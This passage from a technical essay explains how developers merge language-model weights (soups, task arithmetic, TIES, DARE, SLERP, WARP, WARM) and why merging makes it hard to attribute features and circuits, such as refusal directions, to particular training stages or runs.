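Neither developer has published the models that went into its post-training merges, or said how many there were, how it chose them, or what coefficient each received. For Gemma 2, even the merging operation is uncertain, because *WARP* combines models with a different formula from ordinary averaging.

Without the merge coefficients, nobody outside the company can tell how much of each run's weight change is in the release. The parent models are also missing, so outsiders can't check whether a mechanism was present in all of them, in one, or in none. Repeating the merge with one run left out would require both the parents and the coefficients.

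The rule for selecting which models to average can also affect how strong a mechanism is. Suppose a developer trains ten DPO models that differ in how often they refuse, and averages the three that do best on a safety test. DPO produced the refusal mechanism in each of them, but the selection partly determines how strong it is in the released model. Repeating one DPO run with the same data would not reproduce the selection's effect. Meta states a selection rule for the experiments that added image input to Llama 3, where it averaged the best K runs, but gives none for the chat model.

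### Later model families

Google's later reports disclose less about merging than *Gemma 2* does. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the chat models with distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, followed by reinforcement learning based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. BOND trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. WARM (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights.

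Google confirms that Gemma 3 learned from averaged reward models. These influenced the chat model more directly than the one in Llama 3 did, because reinforcement learning uses reward scores to update the chat model. As in Llama 3, the reward models' weights stayed separate from the chat model's. The only evidence that Google also merged the chat models themselves is its mention of WARP. This evidence is fairly good because WARP consists mostly of merging, but an "improved version" could have dropped or changed any of its steps.

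The evidence for Gemma 4 is less direct. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It does not mention merging, WARM or WARP. Eight of the ten people who wrote *WARP* are among the core contributors to Gemma 4, which makes it plausible that Google still merges. But the published description fits both a merge and an unmerged chain, so it would be a mistake to assume either.

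*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) states that its primary base model is a single unmerged checkpoint. The developers also tested averages over the end of pre-training, including one set that drew on 16 checkpoints and another that drew on 13, with several weightings, and reported the results. Stating explicitly that the base was not merged is much more useful than leaving it out, because anyone who compares a fine-tuned model with that base then knows that the base is a real point on a training run.

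*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that a usable description of a merge can be short. It describes the released base model as an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, spaced 25 updates (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart, so the average spans roughly 8 billion tokens. The report names the weighting formula, which favours the later checkpoints, and specifies that the merge covers all of the model's weights. An outsider with the six checkpoint files could rebuild the base model. Meta's account of the same kind of merge in Llama 3 gives neither the number of checkpoints nor their weighting.

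Cohere's *Command A* (2025) gives the fullest description of merging in post-training, for a model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model with SFT, then trained six SFT experts from it, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long and general tasks, and answering from retrieved documents. It averaged the six into one model, trained six more experts from that average with preference or reinforcement-learning methods, and averaged those too. The last phase, called polishing, was further SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

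Both are within-stage merges whose parents share a starting point. Cohere found the coefficients by manual search, raising an expert's coefficient when the merged model was weak in that expert's domain and also trying small changes to all the coefficients. Raising a coefficient usually improved performance in that expert's domain, but the losses elsewhere were much harder to predict.

Cohere also made leave-one-out merges, which test how the merged model would differ without a given training run. It used them to find experts that harmed the others' abilities, measuring performance but not looking for features or circuits. To reduce such conflicts, Cohere included a small amount of data from other domains in each expert's training, which makes it harder to attribute a mechanism to one expert. A refusal feature in the code expert would not be surprising, for example, and tracing a mechanism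 to the safety expert doesn't establish that it came from safety data.

This is enough detail to draw the whole descent graph for Command A, but the stage names are still ambiguous. Cohere used SFT for the first instruct model, for the first six experts and again during polishing, so "SFT produced this feature" could refer to any of the three. Cohere also describes the second six experts inconsistently. Its overview includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for code and mathematics, but according to the section on merging, all six came from offline preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A claim that reinforcement learning produced a mathematical circuit depends on which account is right.

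Cohere's polishing phase adds a complication that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do not have, as their developers describe them. Cohere introduced the phase partly to repair artifacts of merging, so the released weights have been trained further and are no longer an average. A mechanism that arose in one of the merges could have disappeared during polishing, and one that seems to come from polishing could be a repaired version of an earlier mechanism. The merged model from just before polishing would help distinguish these cases, but Cohere released the finished model.

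## How merging methods combine weights

Most merging methods produce weights of the form

θ_merge = θ_start + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + …

Here θ_start is a checkpoint from which all the parents descend, and τ_i = θ_i − θ_start is the task vector of parent i, the total change training made to its weights after that checkpoint. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the coefficients c₁, c₂, and so on, and some choose a separate coefficient for every weight. A coefficient is the closest available measure of a parent's share in the merge, although it measures how much of the parent's weight change is kept rather than how much of a mechanism is kept.

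A model's task vector depends on which starting checkpoint is subtracted from its weights. If a developer reports adding "the DPO task vector" with a coefficient of 0.5, readers need to know which checkpoint the developer subtracted. Subtracting the base model would leave the SFT changes in the vector, so the coefficient would halve those too.

The common origin is also what makes merging work at all. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the units inside a layer have no fixed order. Anyone can shuffle them, rearrange the connecting weights to match, and get a network that computes the same thing. Two networks trained from scratch will therefore usually have different orders, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning from one checkpoint keeps the order that pre-training established. The distance between the parents matters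 too. If L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, the loss of the midpoint between two models exceeds the average of their losses by at most

(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

so parents that stayed close together are safe to average. This limit concerns the loss as a whole, and a mechanism that matters on only a few prompts could disappear without much effect on it.

### Averaging checkpoints and runs

The purpose of checkpoint averaging is to smooth out the noise of individual updates. Song and Zheng trace the idea of merging partly to a 2018 method of this kind, stochastic weight averaging, which found flatter solutions that generalized better. For three successive checkpoints, the average is

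(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/3 = θ₁ + ⅔(θ₂ − θ₁) + ⅓(θ₃ − θ₂)

The average therefore contains everything learned up to θ₁, two thirds of the next weight change and one third of the last. Checkpoint averaging keeps the training stages in order but reduces the effect of the end of the run. For example, Meta averaged checkpoints from the annealing phase of Llama 3, so the last batches of high-quality data should have had less effect on the published base model than on the run's final checkpoint.

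An exponential moving average (EMA) does the same thing continuously. After each update, the developer moves a second copy of the weights a small step toward the current ones:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ)θ_ema + μθ

With an update rate μ of 0.01, the weights from k updates ago have a coefficient of 0.01 × 0.99^k, so about half of the average comes from the last 69 updates. A weight change made more than a few hundred updates ago and kept since is in the average at almost full strength.

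A model soup averages separate runs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, started from the usual practice of fine-tuning a model many times with different settings and keeping only the best result. They averaged the models instead, which costs nothing extra when the finished model runs. A uniform soup uses all k of them:

θ_soup = (1/k) Σ θ_i

Each run has a coefficient of 1/k at every weight, so the lineage is as simple as that of any merge can be.

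In a greedy soup, the developer ranks the candidates by their accuracy on held-out data and tries adding them one at a time, starting with the best. A candidate stays in the soup only if adding it does not lower the soup's accuracy. The candidates that stay have equal coefficients, and the rest have coefficients of zero. Wortsman and colleagues had 72 fine-tuned versions of an image model as candidates in one experiment. If a developer released a soup made this way, an outsider who knew only that there were 72 candidates could not tell how many of them were its parents, or which ones.

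Rejection from a greedy soup is weak evidence about a run's mechanisms, because a candidate may have the same refusal feature as the models already in the soup and be rejected for an unrelated reason. The order also matters, since the test compares each candidate with the soup built so far. Wortsman and colleagues tried random orders as well as the ranked one.

Learned soups use gradient descent on held-out data to find the mixing coefficients, in one version with a separate set for each layer. They are a borderline case of merging without further training, because the parent models' weights stay fixed but an optimizer and a dataset determine how much of each parent enters the result. With separate coefficients for each layer, one training run can supply most of the change in an early layer and little in a late one.

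### Adding and subtracting task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) treats task vectors as things that developers can add, subtract and scale. To combine several abilities in one model, a developer adds the vectors to the starting checkpoint:

θ_new = θ_start + λ Σ τ_i

With n parents and λ = 1/n, this is a uniform soup. A larger λ keeps more of each run's changes. For example, with two parents and λ = 1, the merge adds both sets of changes in full. The coefficients then sum to 2, so the merge is no longer an average. But if the starting checkpoint is the base model, a new feature still comes from post-training as a whole.

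A developer can fine-tune a model on unwanted text and then subtract the resulting task vector to try to remove the tendency to write such text. The fine-tuning run then has a negative coefficient in the merge, and its main effect may be that something is missing from the released model. A search for the training stage that produced each feature in the chat model would miss this run, even though its data shaped the release.

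### TIES: a separate decision for each weight

When two runs push a weight in opposite directions, averaging partly cancels both changes. When only one run needs a weight to change, averaging dilutes that change with the other run's noise. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method to avoid both problems. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute size and set the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20 percent.
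2. Elect a sign: at each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average those that agree: at each weight, take the mean of the entries with the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the other sign.

The result, multiplied by a scaling factor λ (1 by default), goes back onto the starting weights. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) states the last step as

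θ_merge^p = θ_start^p + λ · (1/|A^p|) Σ τ̂_i^p, summed over the parents i in A^p

where p is a single weight, τ̂ is a trimmed task vector and A^p is the set of parents whose sign at p matches the elected one. Because A^p can differ from weight to weight, so can the coefficients.

For example, suppose a network has four weights, runs A and B have the task vectors below, and the developer keeps the larger half of the entries in each.

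| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| B | −2 | 3 | −1 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | none |
| TIES result | 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.15 |

At weight 1, the trimmed entries sum to 2, so the elected sign is positive and B's entry drops out. At weights 2 and 3, only one run has a nonzero entry after trimming. The mean ignores zeros, so those entries keep their full size instead of being halved. Weight 4 returns to its starting value, although both runs moved it in the same direction.

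Every surviving entry here has one owner. A supplies weights 1 and 3, and B supplies weight 2. In the plain average, each run has a coefficient of one half everywhere, while under TIES A's coefficients are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and B's are 0, 1, 0 and 0. No single share describes either parent. Someone could still compute one, for instance by noting that A owns two of the three surviving entries, or 7 of the 10 units of total change. But if a mechanism depends on weight 2, all of that change comes from B, whatever A's overall share may be. (In a real merge, several parents often agree at the same weight and then divide it equally.)

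Leaving out a parent can also have a surprising effect. Weight 1 stays at 4 without B, so B looks irrelevant to it. But if A is left out, weight 1 becomes −2 rather than 0, because B's overruled entry takes effect. This is preemption, as in the example of the two assassins.

The vote makes TIES sensitive to small differences between runs. If A's first entry were 2.1, the merged value at weight 1 would be 2.1, but if it were 1.9, B would win the vote and the merged value would be −2. The plain average would change only from 0.05 to −0.05. A change of random seed could therefore determine which parent supplies a weight. Yadav and colleagues found conflicting signs even between models fine-tuned on the same task.

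Some older methods also set coefficients weight by weight, but without a vote. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, multiply each parent's value by an estimate of how much that parent's predictions depend on the weight in question:

θ_merge^p = Σ λ_i F_i^p θ_i^p / Σ λ_i F_i^p

F_i^p is the Fisher information, which is estimated by averaging the squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities over training examples, and λ_i is an optional overall coefficient for each parent. If F is 9 for one parent and 1 for the other at some weight, and the λ's are equal, the first parent supplies 90 percent of the merged value. At the next weight the proportions may be reversed. Even if a report gives λ exactly, outsiders also need the Fisher values to calculate the actual coefficients.

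RegMean, which Yadav and colleagues use as a baseline, goes a step further. For each linear layer it finds the weights whose outputs are closest to those of all the parents on their own inputs:

W_merge = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

Xᵢ holds the inputs that reach the layer in parent i, and Wᵢ is that parent's weight matrix for the layer. A parent's coefficient is now a matrix, so one weight in the merged model can depend on many weights in the same parent. The data the developer uses to collect the inputs also affects the merge.

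### DARE: random deletion

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", deletes most of a task vector at random before merging. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and divide the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, nine tenths of the changes vanish and the rest become ten times as large. The expected value of each entry τ is unchanged:

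p · 0 + (1 − p) · τ/(1 − p) = τ

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so its expected output is unchanged too.

This holds on average over many random deletions, but a developer makes only one. For a single weight, the variance is τ²p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the standard deviation is three times the size of the original change. But each output of a layer sums over thousands of weights, so much of this noise can cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses this law-of-large-numbers argument to explain why the model's loss stays roughly the same. Yu and colleagues describe their own proof as rough, and it covers only linear operations.

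Developers use DARE in a merge to reduce interference between the parent models. If a developer applies it with p = 0.9 to two task vectors, 81 percent of the weights get no change from either vector, 18 percent get a change from exactly one, and only 1 percent get changes from both. The developer then combines the thinned vectors by addition, averaging or TIES.

As in the TIES example, most of the changed weights get their change from only one parent, but here that parent is selected at random. Averaged over the whole network, A's coefficient is the same as in an ordinary merge, but at any particular weight it is either zero or ten times that. Repeating the merge exactly, or leaving out one parent while holding everything else fixed, requires the random pattern of deletions as well as the parents and the formula. DELLA, a variant that *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained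 Large-Scale Models* mentions, makes the deletions depend on the size of each change rather than purely on chance.

Yu and colleagues found that DARE works when weights change by less than 0.002, as they usually do in SFT. With continued pre-training, the changes quickly reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. A DARE merge therefore probably combines light fine-tunes of one base model, not models with long additional pre-training.

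### SLERP: keeping the length of the change

Plain averaging shortens task vectors whenever they point in different directions. Suppose two runs from the same checkpoint produce perpendicular task vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras, their average has length √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so the merged model is closer to the starting checkpoint than either parent is.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) corrects for this by following the arc between the two task vectors instead of the straight line. If Ω is the angle between them,

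θ_slerp = θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] τ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] τ₂

The parameter λ runs from 0 (only the first run) to 1 (only the second). At λ = 0.5, both SLERP coefficients equal 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)). For perpendicular unit vectors, each coefficient is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a linear average. The SLERP result therefore has length √(0.71² + 0.71²) ≈ 1, while the linear average has length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

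SLERP makes a smaller correction when the angle between task vectors is smaller. Ramé and colleagues, who use SLERP in WARP, found that task vectors from separate reinforcement-learning runs were nearly perpendicular, and they cite angles of 40 to 80 degrees for supervised fine-tuning. At those angles, the SLERP coefficient would be between 0.53 and 0.65. The researchers suspect that reinforcement-learning runs diverge more because each model trains on its own answers, whereas supervised models all imitate the same ones.

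The two SLERP coefficients can sum to more than one, which looks wrong for something that people call averaging. Rewriting the perpendicular case in terms of whole checkpoints explains it:

θ_slerp = 0.71θ₁ + 0.71θ₂ − 0.41θ_start

SLERP gives the starting checkpoint a negative coefficient, so the merged model is farther from that checkpoint than a plain average would be. The negative coefficient doesn't remove anything the starting model had learned, because θ₁ and θ₂ both contain it in full. If the runs started from an SFT model, the merged model contains the full SFT change exactly once.

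SLERP only has this effect on task vectors. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that the full weights of two fine-tuned models are almost parallel, and at an angle near zero the formula reduces to plain averaging. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that SLERP on full weights behaved very much like a linear average. Without further detail, "merged with SLERP" in a release note could therefore mean coefficients of 0.5 or of 0.71.

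With more than two runs, the order of merging matters. Ramé and colleagues merge the first two, then add the third with λ = 1/3, the fourth with λ = 1/4, and so on. For three perpendicular vectors of equal length, this gives coefficients of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. A linear average built up in the same way would give each run exactly one third. The difference is small, but runs meant to count equally can have unequal coefficients because of the order in which they are listed.

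### WARP, step by step

WARP, which Google cites for merging in Gemma 2, combines several of these operations. It starts with an SFT model and a reward model, and is designed to raise the reward without moving the chat model so far from the SFT model that it forgets things or learns to exploit flaws in the reward model.

Each reinforcement-learning run has a moving-average anchor. RLHF normally includes a penalty for giving answers that a reference model would find improbable, and the reference is usually the frozen SFT model. WARP uses an EMA of the run's own weights instead, with an update rate of 0.01. The adjusted reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

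r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ema(y|x)]

where π and π_ema are the probabilities that the current model and the anchor give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The anchor trails behind the model, so the penalty holds the run near the SFT model at first and gradually loosens. The EMA weights do not enter the merge. They affect the chat model only through the training objective, much as a reward model does, so in a lineage graph the anchor belongs with the data arrows and not with the weight arrows.

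WARP then merges the separately trained models with SLERP, layer by layer. The standard setup has two runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the order of the prompts. Tracing a mechanism to one of these runs would only link it to an arbitrary difference in prompt order. Ramé and colleagues also tried merging a run that penalized long answers with one that did not, and tracing a mechanism to one of those runs would give some information about the effect of the objective.

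The next step interpolates from the merged model back toward the weights the runs started from. Ramé and colleagues usually set the merged model's coefficient η to 0.3, which keeps 30 percent of the merged change. The next iteration starts from the resulting model and repeats the runs, the merge and the interpolation. They ran up to five iterations. After the last one, the developer picks a final η to balance reward against closeness to the SFT model.

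Suppose a developer does two iterations with two runs each. All four task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, η is 0.5 in both iterations, and the final move is toward the SFT model. The coefficients then change as follows.

| After this step | Each first-iteration run | Each second-iteration run |
|---|---|---|
| First SLERP merge | 0.71 | not yet trained |
| Move back toward the SFT model | 0.35 | not yet trained |
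| Second SLERP merge | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Final move toward the SFT model | 0.18 | 0.35 |

If a₁ and a₂ are the task vectors of the first-iteration runs, and b₁ and b₂ those of the second, the release is approximately

θ_release = θ_SFT + 0.18(a₁ + a₂) + 0.35(b₁ + b₂)

The early runs have half the coefficient of the later ones because theirs is halved one more time. A third iteration would not dilute the first any further, because each iteration moves back toward its own starting point during training, which leaves earlier changes intact. All iterations before the last would therefore have a coefficient of 0.18.

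If the developer makes the final move back toward the start of the second iteration instead of the SFT model, only the second-iteration changes shrink, and all four runs end up at 0.35. Ramé and colleagues found a similar trade-off between reward and closeness to the SFT model with both destinations, so a developer might consider the two recipes interchangeable, but they can differ by a factor of two in how much of the early runs they keep.

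Even when every coefficient is known, the first iteration's share depends on how it is measured. The first iteration accounts for one third of the sum of the coefficients but one fifth of the squared length of the overall change. Both figures understate its role in another sense, because the second-iteration runs started from weights that the first iteration had already changed.

Attribution to RLHF as a whole is much clearer, because the formula adds only changes from reinforcement learning to the unscaled SFT weights.

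### Where the reward comes in

WARP stands for "weight averaged rewarded policies", where a policy is a model trained by reinforcement learning. "Rewarded" refers to the training objective of each run before the merge. The standard merge of two runs gives both models the same coefficient, regardless of their reward scores.

In rewarded soups, each run has a different reward, which can also influence the coefficients. For news summaries, for example, *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) used one reward model that judged completeness and another that judged factual accuracy. The developer chooses the coefficients after training to suit a user's preferences, and can do so by trying many combinations on validation examples and keeping the one that scores best. Two releases could then have the same parents and differ only in their coefficients.

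A rewarded soup is in one respect easier to interpret than a standard WARP merge, because its runs differ only in their reward. If a mechanism appears in the accuracy run but not in the completeness run, the difference in reward is the obvious explanation, although random variation between runs could also be the cause.

In WARM, the reward-model averaging that Google adapted for Gemma 3, Ramé and colleagues train M reward models on the same preference data with somewhat different settings and take their plain average:

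φ_WARM = (1/M) Σ φ_i

Because these weights stay out of the chat model, a chat model trained in a single run with WARM still has an unbroken sequence of checkpoints. However, it is difficult to trace a mechanism back past the reward to one of the M reward models, because all the reward scores used in training came from their weight-averaged model.

In Baklava, a variant of WARM, each reward model starts from a different checkpoint of the same SFT run. Their average therefore fully includes the SFT updates made before the earliest of these checkpoints and weights each later update by the fraction of reward models that started after it, as in checkpoint averaging.

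For coefficients that literally come from a performance measure, the better example is metrics-weighted averaging. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, combine checkpoints from one run and give each a coefficient based on its training loss ℓ:

w_i = (1/ℓ_i) / Σ (1/ℓ_j)

Two checkpoints with losses of 1.00 and 1.05 would get coefficients of 0.512 and 0.488, which is close to a plain average. Yu and Choi therefore add a penalty that reduces the coefficients of lower-ranked checkpoints more steeply. They also tried replacing the loss with the number of training steps, which gives later checkpoints larger coefficients. Either way, the parents all come from one run, and the metric only determines how much of the later training the merged model keeps.

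## What combining weights does to features and circuits

Because neural networks are nonlinear, a merge that keeps half of a run's weight change does not necessarily keep half of its refusal feature.

### Effects of one parent and effects of two

Let f(θ) be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the score a model gives to a particular next token or the measured strength of a mechanism. Near the shared starting point, a Taylor expansion gives its approximate value in a merge of two parents:

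f(θ_0 + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂) ≈ f(θ_0) + c₁ g·τ₁ + c₂ g·τ₂ + ½c₁² τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½c₂² τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + c₁c₂ τ₁ᵀHτ₂

The gradient g gives the effect of a small change in each weight. The matrix H holds the second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another.

The first-order terms, those with g, are easy to attribute. Each involves one parent and is proportional to that parent's coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.5 gives half of that parent's first-order effect. If the expansion had only these terms, the parents' contributions would add up to the total. The terms with c₁² and c₂² also involve one parent each, but a coefficient of 0.5 reduces them to a quarter. The last term, the cross term, vanishes if either parent is left out, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone. A merge of n parents has a cross term for each of its n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and higher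 orders add terms that involve three or more parents at once.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured an exact version of the cross term in a language model. Zhu fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tasks, including code and safety, and ran the same prompts through four models: the base, the base plus task vector A, the base plus task vector B, and the base plus both. At each layer, the interaction is

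I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

where h is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Everything that one parent does alone cancels, including its nonlinear effects. At the layers where Zhu intervened, I was 1.5 to 14 percent as long as the activations themselves. That sounds negligible, but it was up to 0.6 times the typical variation in activations between prompts, and a feature such as the refusal direction is a difference between prompts.

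The subtraction is also sensitive to rounding error, because the four activations are nearly equal. At ordinary training precision, rounding error accounted for 75 to 90 percent of the interaction that individual layers seemed to create.

### When the first-order terms are enough

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the first-order approximation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned the models separately on eight image-classification tasks and added the eight task vectors to the starting weights. They then repeated the addition in a version of the network that kept only the first-order terms. In the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 48.4 percent before fine-tuning to 71.4 percent in the real network, but only to 57.1 percent in the first-order version. In the largest model, it rose from 64.4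 percent to 85.1 percent in the real network and 75.2 percent in the first-order version. The first-order terms alone therefore produced about 40 to 50 percent of the improvement.

In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) took a CLIP model fine-tuned on task A, added 20 percent of the task vector for task B, and tried to predict how the model's outputs on task A would change. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95 when they used derivatives taken at model A, but only 0.12 when they used derivatives taken at the shared starting point.

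To leading order, the two predictions differ by the cross term τ_AᵀHτ_B. Run B's effect on task A therefore depended heavily on how run A had already changed the weights. In such a case, a researcher cannot measure the effect of run B once, relative to the base model, and expect to find the same effect in the merge.

A first-order approximation may not hold even when the weights stay close to their starting point. Derivatives taken at points equally far from model A, but in random directions, predicted the change almost as well as those taken at model A. Movement along A's own task vector mattered most. The derivatives also changed mostly within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the weights had covered only about a fifth of their final distance.

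Language models came closer to the first-order picture in small tests with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, predictions from the starting point had a similarity of 0.23 to 0.68, while predictions from the fine-tuned model reached 0.92. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the corresponding figures were about 0.53 and about 0.97. These tests, which Hidekel and Raviv call pilots, measured the side effects of B on task A, not how B's own ability scales with its coefficient.

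Long fine-tuning seems to make merging work less well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, averaged the weights of image models with varying amounts of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the original models for longer improved the merged model at first and then made it worse, sometimes much worse, which optimization theory alone would not predict.

### Low loss between two models

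Merging often works well despite this. One explanation is linear mode connectivity, meaning the loss stays roughly constant along the straight line between two models' weights, including at the midpoint, which is their average.

The conference tutorial *Model Merging*, by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes the standard experiment on linear connectivity. Researchers train a network for a while, copy it, and continue training both copies with different random noise. The copies are linearly connected if the shared phase was long enough, whereas networks trained independently from the beginning are not. Pre-training has a similar effect on later fine-tuning runs. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the other common way to get linear connectivity is to rearrange one network's units to match the other's.

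Besides a shared start, the learning rate can affect how well models merge. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) report in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* that image models trained with a larger learning rate, up to a limit, produced better models when averaged than equally accurate ones trained with a smaller rate. They saw a similar pattern in a two-layer language model. The parents' scores alone therefore do not predict how well they will merge.

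Low loss along a path is weak evidence about which circuits the networks on it use, because different circuits can produce equally good answers. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained one image classifier on pictures with a small box whose position indicated the correct label, and another on the same pictures without the box. The first relied on the box, so its accuracy fell when they placed the box at random, while the second ignored it. A curved path of low loss still connected the two models. The network stops relying on the box somewhere along that path, but the loss can't be used to locate the change.

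Merging follows the straight line between the two models' weights, where Lubana and colleagues found a loss barrier even after rearranging the units. They conclude that a barrier on this line implies different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier does not imply that the mechanisms are the same. Their definition of sameness is also weaker than a shared circuit. They count two models as similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact, even if the models use different components.

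### Averaged activations and separate tasks

Cross-task linearity concerns activations, which makes it more relevant to features. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, define it as the property that, at every layer ℓ,

h_ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αh_ℓ(θ₁) + (1 − α)h_ℓ(θ₂)

Averaging two models' weights gives about the same activations as averaging their activations. The tests used image models and T5, a language model, with parents fine-tuned on different tasks from one pre-trained checkpoint. The merged model's activations had nearly the same direction and length as the average of the parents' activations, and the two were much more alike than the parents' activations were to each other. In image models, more pre-training strengthened the effect, while the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

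If this held exactly, merging would treat many features very simply. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages of activations, so the merged model's direction would be the average of its parents' directions:

r_merge ≈ ½r₁ + ½r₂

If only the first parent separated harmful from harmless prompts, the merged model would separate them half as far, and all of that separation would come from the first parent. But this separation affects behaviour only through later layers that respond to it. If fine-tuning also created that response, averaging the weights weakens it too, and the effect on refusals may fall by more than half.

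Zhu confirmed that cross-task linearity holds in merged language models, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98. The similarities were about equally high for every pair of tasks, though some pairs interfered twice as much as others. A high similarity therefore does not guarantee that merging left a particular feature unchanged.

Weight disentanglement is a condition on outputs. A network has it if each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs:

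f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_iτ_i) = g_0(x) + Σ g_i(x; α_iτ_i)

Each g_i is zero for inputs outside task i, and g_0 is zero for inputs inside any of the tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that adding task vectors requires this property but does not require the network to be linear. They measured how often predictions on one task changed when they also added the other task's vector. In CLIP, such changes were rare near the pre-trained weights and more common when they scaled the vectors beyond full size. Randomly initialized networks lacked the property, so pre-training seems to create it.

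Disentanglement would help attribution for a merge of specialists. If adding a code expert changes nothing on harmful requests, a researcher can attribute the merged model's refusals to the other parents. It would help much less with a merge like Gemma 2's, where the runs may have differed only in their hyperparameters. Those runs share the same kinds of prompts, and the definition of disentanglement assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common.

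### A circuit made of two weights

A very small example shows what can happen to a circuit. Suppose that a circuit's strength is the product of two weights, a and b. In the circuit that continues repeated sequences, a could stand for how strongly the previous-token head writes its information, and b for how strongly the induction head uses it. Both are zero in the base model. If a developer averages parents with weights (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the strength is

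¼(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The first two terms come from one parent each, and the last two each combine a change in one parent with a change in the other. There is no first-order term, because changing either weight has no effect while the other is zero.

| Parents A and B | Merged weights | Due to single parents | Due to the pair | Merged strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
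| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only A has the circuit, the merged model keeps it at a quarter of its strength, even though A's coefficient is one half. Merging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives exactly the same weights, although neither parent has the circuit, so no analysis of the released model could tell the two histories apart.

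Some summaries of the parents would not help either. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference as the variance of the task vectors across parents. It also defines a coherence ratio for each weight, which here amounts to the square of the average change, divided by the average of the squared changes. In the toy circuit, the ratio is 1 for identical parents and 0 for opposite ones, but 0.5 for both merges in between.

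This also limits how much merging methods can help interpretability. Khan, Nief and colleagues' survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) suggests they can help because they separate task-specific weights from redundant or generic ones. Sorting the weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would correctly show that a came from one run and b from the other, but it would not show where the circuit came from, because neither run produced it.

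The gap between the merge and simple bookkeeping has a short formula:

merged strength − average of the parents' strengths = −¼(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

The gap is zero if the parents agree on either weight. For example, if pre-training had already built the first half of the circuit, so that a is 1 in the base model and in both parents, and only run A changes b from 0 to 1, the merged strength is exactly 0.5. The first-order approximation therefore works best when post-training only switches on something the base model already had, and worst when it builds several interdependent parts.

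Because dilution compounds, averaging six parents when only one has the circuit reduces its strength to 1/36, or about 3 percent. Real networks contain thresholds and normalization, so their behaviour need not weaken in proportion, but a researcher could easily miss a circuit this weak. Adding the task vectors at full size avoids the dilution and would give both of the middle merges in the table a strength of 1.

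Merging opposite parents creates a new problem for attribution. The circuit appears in both training runs but disappears in the merge, so comparing the base model with the released model would suggest that post-training never produced it.

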